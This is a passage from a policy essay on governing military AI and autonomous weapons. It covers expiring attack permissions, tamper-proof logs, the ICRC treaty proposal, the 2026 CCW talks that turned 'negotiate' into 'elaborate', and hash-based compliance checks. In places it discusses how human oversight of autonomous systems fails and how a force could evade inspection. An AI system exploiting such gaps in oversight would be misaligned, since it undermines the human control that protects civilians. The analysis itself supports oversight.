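A headquarters could measure how often its own staff approve false targets by borrowing a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. Suppose it mixes 50 false targets into the list each month and reviewers approve 20 of them. They are missing about 40%, or between 26% and 54% allowing for chance. Few forces would welcome this result, but it would be more useful to them than the software's accuracy score. If a false target went unnoticed, however, the force could fire a real missile at it. Planners could place the false targets in empty desert to limit the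 harm, but reviewers would probably learn to recognise them.

These measures reduce the number of targets a force can strike, so pressure from senior leaders tends to defeat them. Senior officials pushed for speed before the Minab strike, and a commander who can waive a minimum review time is likely to do so on the first day of a war.

### A stop that works without a link

Human Rights Watch also wanted the expert group's text to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon. Operators can send a stop order, but jamming can block it. Designers can instead let the weapon attack only while it has a valid permission, so that it cannot attack if no permission arrives.

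If each permission to attack lasts ten minutes and the operator's station renews it every minute, a drone that loses its link can attack for at most ten more minutes. The enemy has to jam the link for at least nine minutes to disarm the drone, so brief interference does not disarm it. A longer permission resists jamming better but leaves the drone unsupervised for longer, so the force has to choose a length that balances the two.

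The scheme fails if a computer keeps renewing the permission while the operator is asleep. An enemy who learned how to cancel permissions could also disarm the whole fleet. Where jamming lasts for hours, as it does along much of the front in Ukraine, a force using this scheme would lose most of the benefit of autonomy. The scheme would be practical for ships, bases and quiet sectors, but armies would probably switch it off where the fighting is worst.

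### Records that survive the explosion

Investigators need the software version, the settings, the sensor images, the on-screen warnings and the time of each approval. These records are easy to keep for targeting software but harder for a single-use drone, because it destroys its own log.

A drone can store one 0.1-megabyte image a second for two hours in about 720 megabytes. Sending all of that over a slow link of 100 kilobits a second would take 16 hours. Sending a single image takes 8 seconds, and a drone that locks on from 1 kilometre away at 100 km/h has 36 seconds before impact. A force could therefore keep at least a picture of the target the drone selected. The drone would need a transmitter, which adds weight and may give away its position, and the link would not work through jamming.

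The record of what an AI agent does in a network has to be kept on a machine that the agent cannot alter. A brain-computer interface's log of what the decoder read may also show that the soldier was afraid or exhausted, which is a reason to restrict who can open it.

Even an excellent log does not show why a neural network classified a bus as a tank. The force that made the mistake usually owns the log, so it can withhold it from everyone else.

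### The Red Cross proposal

An army can drop these measures when they become inconvenient. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to impose some of them. According to Anews, the treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict all others.

In 2021, the ICRC proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons. States would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. They would limit how long, over how wide an area and at what scale a weapon operates, and would use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

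Under this scheme, a Harpy that hunts radars over open sea and a ship's missile defences would both be lawful. A sentry gun that automatically fires at anyone who crosses a line would be unlawful. A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would also be unlawful, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature.

The ban on targeting people is the more original of the two bans, since existing law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective. The argument for it is partly ethical, that a machine should not decide who dies, and partly practical. A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor may be unable to detect this. The ban would, oddly, protect a healthy soldier on foot but not the same soldier inside a truck, though it would be much easier to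 apply than a rule that required the weapon to recognise surrender.

The ban on unpredictable weapons does not specify how unpredictable a weapon must be to be prohibited. A manufacturer whose drone has completed 300 trials without a failure will call it predictable. Unless the treaty states how much testing is enough, and under what conditions, each state will decide for itself.

Twelve days after the CCW's review conference ended, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called for states to return to a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

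### The case against new rules

Russia's delegate said at the preparatory meeting on 8 September that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. He also thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

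Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and that it sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement. The US delegate proposed that states work out in more detail how existing law applies and voluntarily tell each other what they do. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security conditions. Turkey opposes any step towards a binding instrument.

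The best argument against rules for specific technologies is that they become outdated. If a treaty had required a person to approve every shot, a ship could not defend itself against a salvo of missiles arriving within seconds. A rule written for today's drones might also ban a later weapon that would spare more civilians. General duties such as distinction avoid this problem because they apply to any weapon.

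This is a good objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but a much weaker one to the ICRC's proposal, which would still allow missile defences. If, as the American position implies, experts still need years to work out how the existing rules apply, a commander cannot get much guidance from them now. Austria argued for new rules for this reason, saying that without legal clarity each state would interpret the existing rules in its own way. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* suggests that an all-or-nothing debate about a ban hides points on which states may agree.

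### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a non-binding text by consensus on 4 September. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that international humanitarian law applies, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

The description depends on what a weapon can do. According to a UN transcript, the chair said that what a system was designed for does not matter. On that reading, an air-defence gun with an automatic mode counts even if its crew mostly fires it by hand. The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have picked themselves. If an officer fires a missile at a particular column and the missile selects which vehicle to hit, it seems to fall outside the description. The description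 does cover a drone sent to find any tank in a valley.

Negotiators removed several provisions at the end of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Ynet, relaying a Washington Post report, describes about 15 hours of closed talks through the night, with about ten lawyers each from the United States and Russia. The two countries forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

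The deletions weakened the fifth condition of control more than the first. The chair said the measures to reduce risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A force could hardly meet that requirement with a weapon it cannot predict, so some of the first condition remains without the deleted word. The fifth condition lost traceability, and France listed the practical side of accountability among the matters still missing, along with legal reviews of modified systems, technical tests and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings.

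The text also leaves out AI that proposes targets to people, such as the AI Israel's army has used in Gaza, according to *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, HeadTopics' copy of a report by the German site heise. The text would therefore not have applied to Maven before the Minab strike. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, had warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI in general. The United States did not attend a separate UN meeting on military AI in June 2026 (Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

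### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in November, had to decide what to do with this text. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Most of the parties that spoke seem to have agreed.

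*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. A binding protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. The expert group now has two years, rather than the five the United States had asked for, to elaborate an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding.

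Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, blames both powers. But Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays a Guardian report in which diplomats said Russia obstructed the talks deliberately, while the American delegates looked for a compromise. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. If so, the ICRC's basic division may survive even though the words are gone.

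The remaining states are hard to sort into two camps. The Guardian counts France and Germany among those that resisted binding law. But France had said in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate, and the German foreign ministry told heise it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol, without ruling out something weaker. Both would ban weapons that operate entirely beyond human control and regulate the others. China committed itself to very little by welcoming the September report and asking for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

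All 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) must agree before they can adopt anything, which, as Creutz (2026) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, lets a single great power block a decision. Consensus usually also pushes parties towards concessions, but Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, finds that it has not done so in the CCW, because several great powers consistently oppose new rules while weaker states form coalitions against them.

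Russia does not need a veto to protect its own army from a binding CCW protocol, because a protocol applies only to states that accept it. Russia could let the others adopt one without joining it. Instead, it blocked even the word "negotiate", which suggests it expects a protocol to put pressure on states that stay out as well.

### Routes outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the secretary-general to collect views, and 166 voted for another a year later, according to CIVICUS Lens. The 163 states that supported the call for negotiations in October 2026 did so in a committee vote, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, support has stayed about as high, although calling for negotiations is much more demanding than asking for views.

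Such resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can convene a conference or adopt a treaty text. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. States can also negotiate on their own. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021, citing the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

Those treaties are stricter than anything the CCW would have produced, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of them, and a treaty on autonomous weapons can be expected to follow the same pattern. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all left the mine treaty by early 2026 because they feared Russia. Similar fears could drive members out of a treaty on autonomous weapons faster, since jamming makes autonomy more useful than mines to a threatened army. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate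 but argues that the talks should stay in the CCW, because splitting them across several forums could deepen divisions. India also prefers the CCW, because the major military powers belong to it.

A treaty without those powers could still ban companies in its member states from supplying such weapons or their parts. Such a ban would have limited reach. The minicomputers in Russia's Molniya drones come from Nvidia, an American company.

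Voluntary declarations are easier to sign, but even they are losing support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, only 35 of 85 countries signed the follow-up (CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

### Rules for cyber operations and neurotechnology

No treaty deals specifically with military cyber operations. In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed without a vote. Under one, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public where this would break their obligations under international law. Another encourages states to report software vulnerabilities, which conflicts with keeping them for later use, as the NSA did. Russia accepted the norms, and NotPetya spread two years later.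 A permanent UN forum, which also decides by consensus, took over the subject in 2026.

In 2024, an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber activities in war. It is not binding either. More agreed norms cover cyber operations than autonomous weapons, but there is no comparable plan to turn them into an instrument. The rules that bind armed forces are those of IHL, though what counts as an "attack" is disputed.

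Fewer measures exist for controlling neurotechnology. In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect brain data and mental privacy and to insist on free and informed consent, and it warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. These principles would help a pilot who does not want a sensor in the helmet.

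The recommendation does not bind armed forces. Member states must submit a UNESCO recommendation to their national authorities, but those authorities need not act on it. A government could write its principles into military regulations, but the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026 and Israel left in 2018. Stricter laws often do not cover military use. The European Union's AI Act restricts software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

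The rules on autonomous weapons might cover some brain-computer interfaces. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) covered weapons that select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Koecke's Mode B gun fires on a brain signal that occurs before the soldier is aware of it. It is unclear whether such a signal counts as intervention, and the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

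### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos and watch soldiers blow up stocks of mines. Autonomy is harder to count because, according to Ynet, it is software built into existing drones, cruise missiles and gun turrets. Two drones may be identical except that one waits for approval before it attacks. Once an inspection is over, an operator could change that setting in seconds.

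Reading the code would not settle the question either. Inspectors would have to be sure that the code they read was the version installed on the drone, and armed forces will not willingly show them their code. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

Outsiders can sometimes tell that no person supervised or approved an attack. A drone with neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable cannot have had a human supervisor in flight. The number of attacks can also be evidence. If each approval takes at least 30 seconds, twenty operators can approve at most 2,400 attacks in an hour, so if a force made 3,000, at least 600 had no individual approval. But few forces attack that fast, and outsiders cannot tell from a lower number whether people approved each attack. As Anews notes, public information does not always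 establish how far people were involved.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An armed force would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack and keep the record secret. It would also compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record, and deposit the hash with an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the force would show the record to inspectors, who could recompute the hash and check whether it matched the deposited one.

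Inspectors would not need to check everything. If 5% of 1,000 attacks lacked human approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

This works only if the force reports every attack, and an army that wanted to cheat would leave its autonomous attacks off the list. Inspectors could compare the list with craters and wreckage, but rarely during a war. Even a matching record would show only that someone pressed a button, not that they had looked at the target.

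Imperfect checks may still be worth having. In the earlier game between two states, each state would restrain itself only if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would too. A sample of records could raise a state's confidence from 60% to 70%, past that threshold. States have also accepted bans without inspections, such as the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, because they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. A drone that keeps going when the enemy jams it is worth far more to them than a blinding laser.
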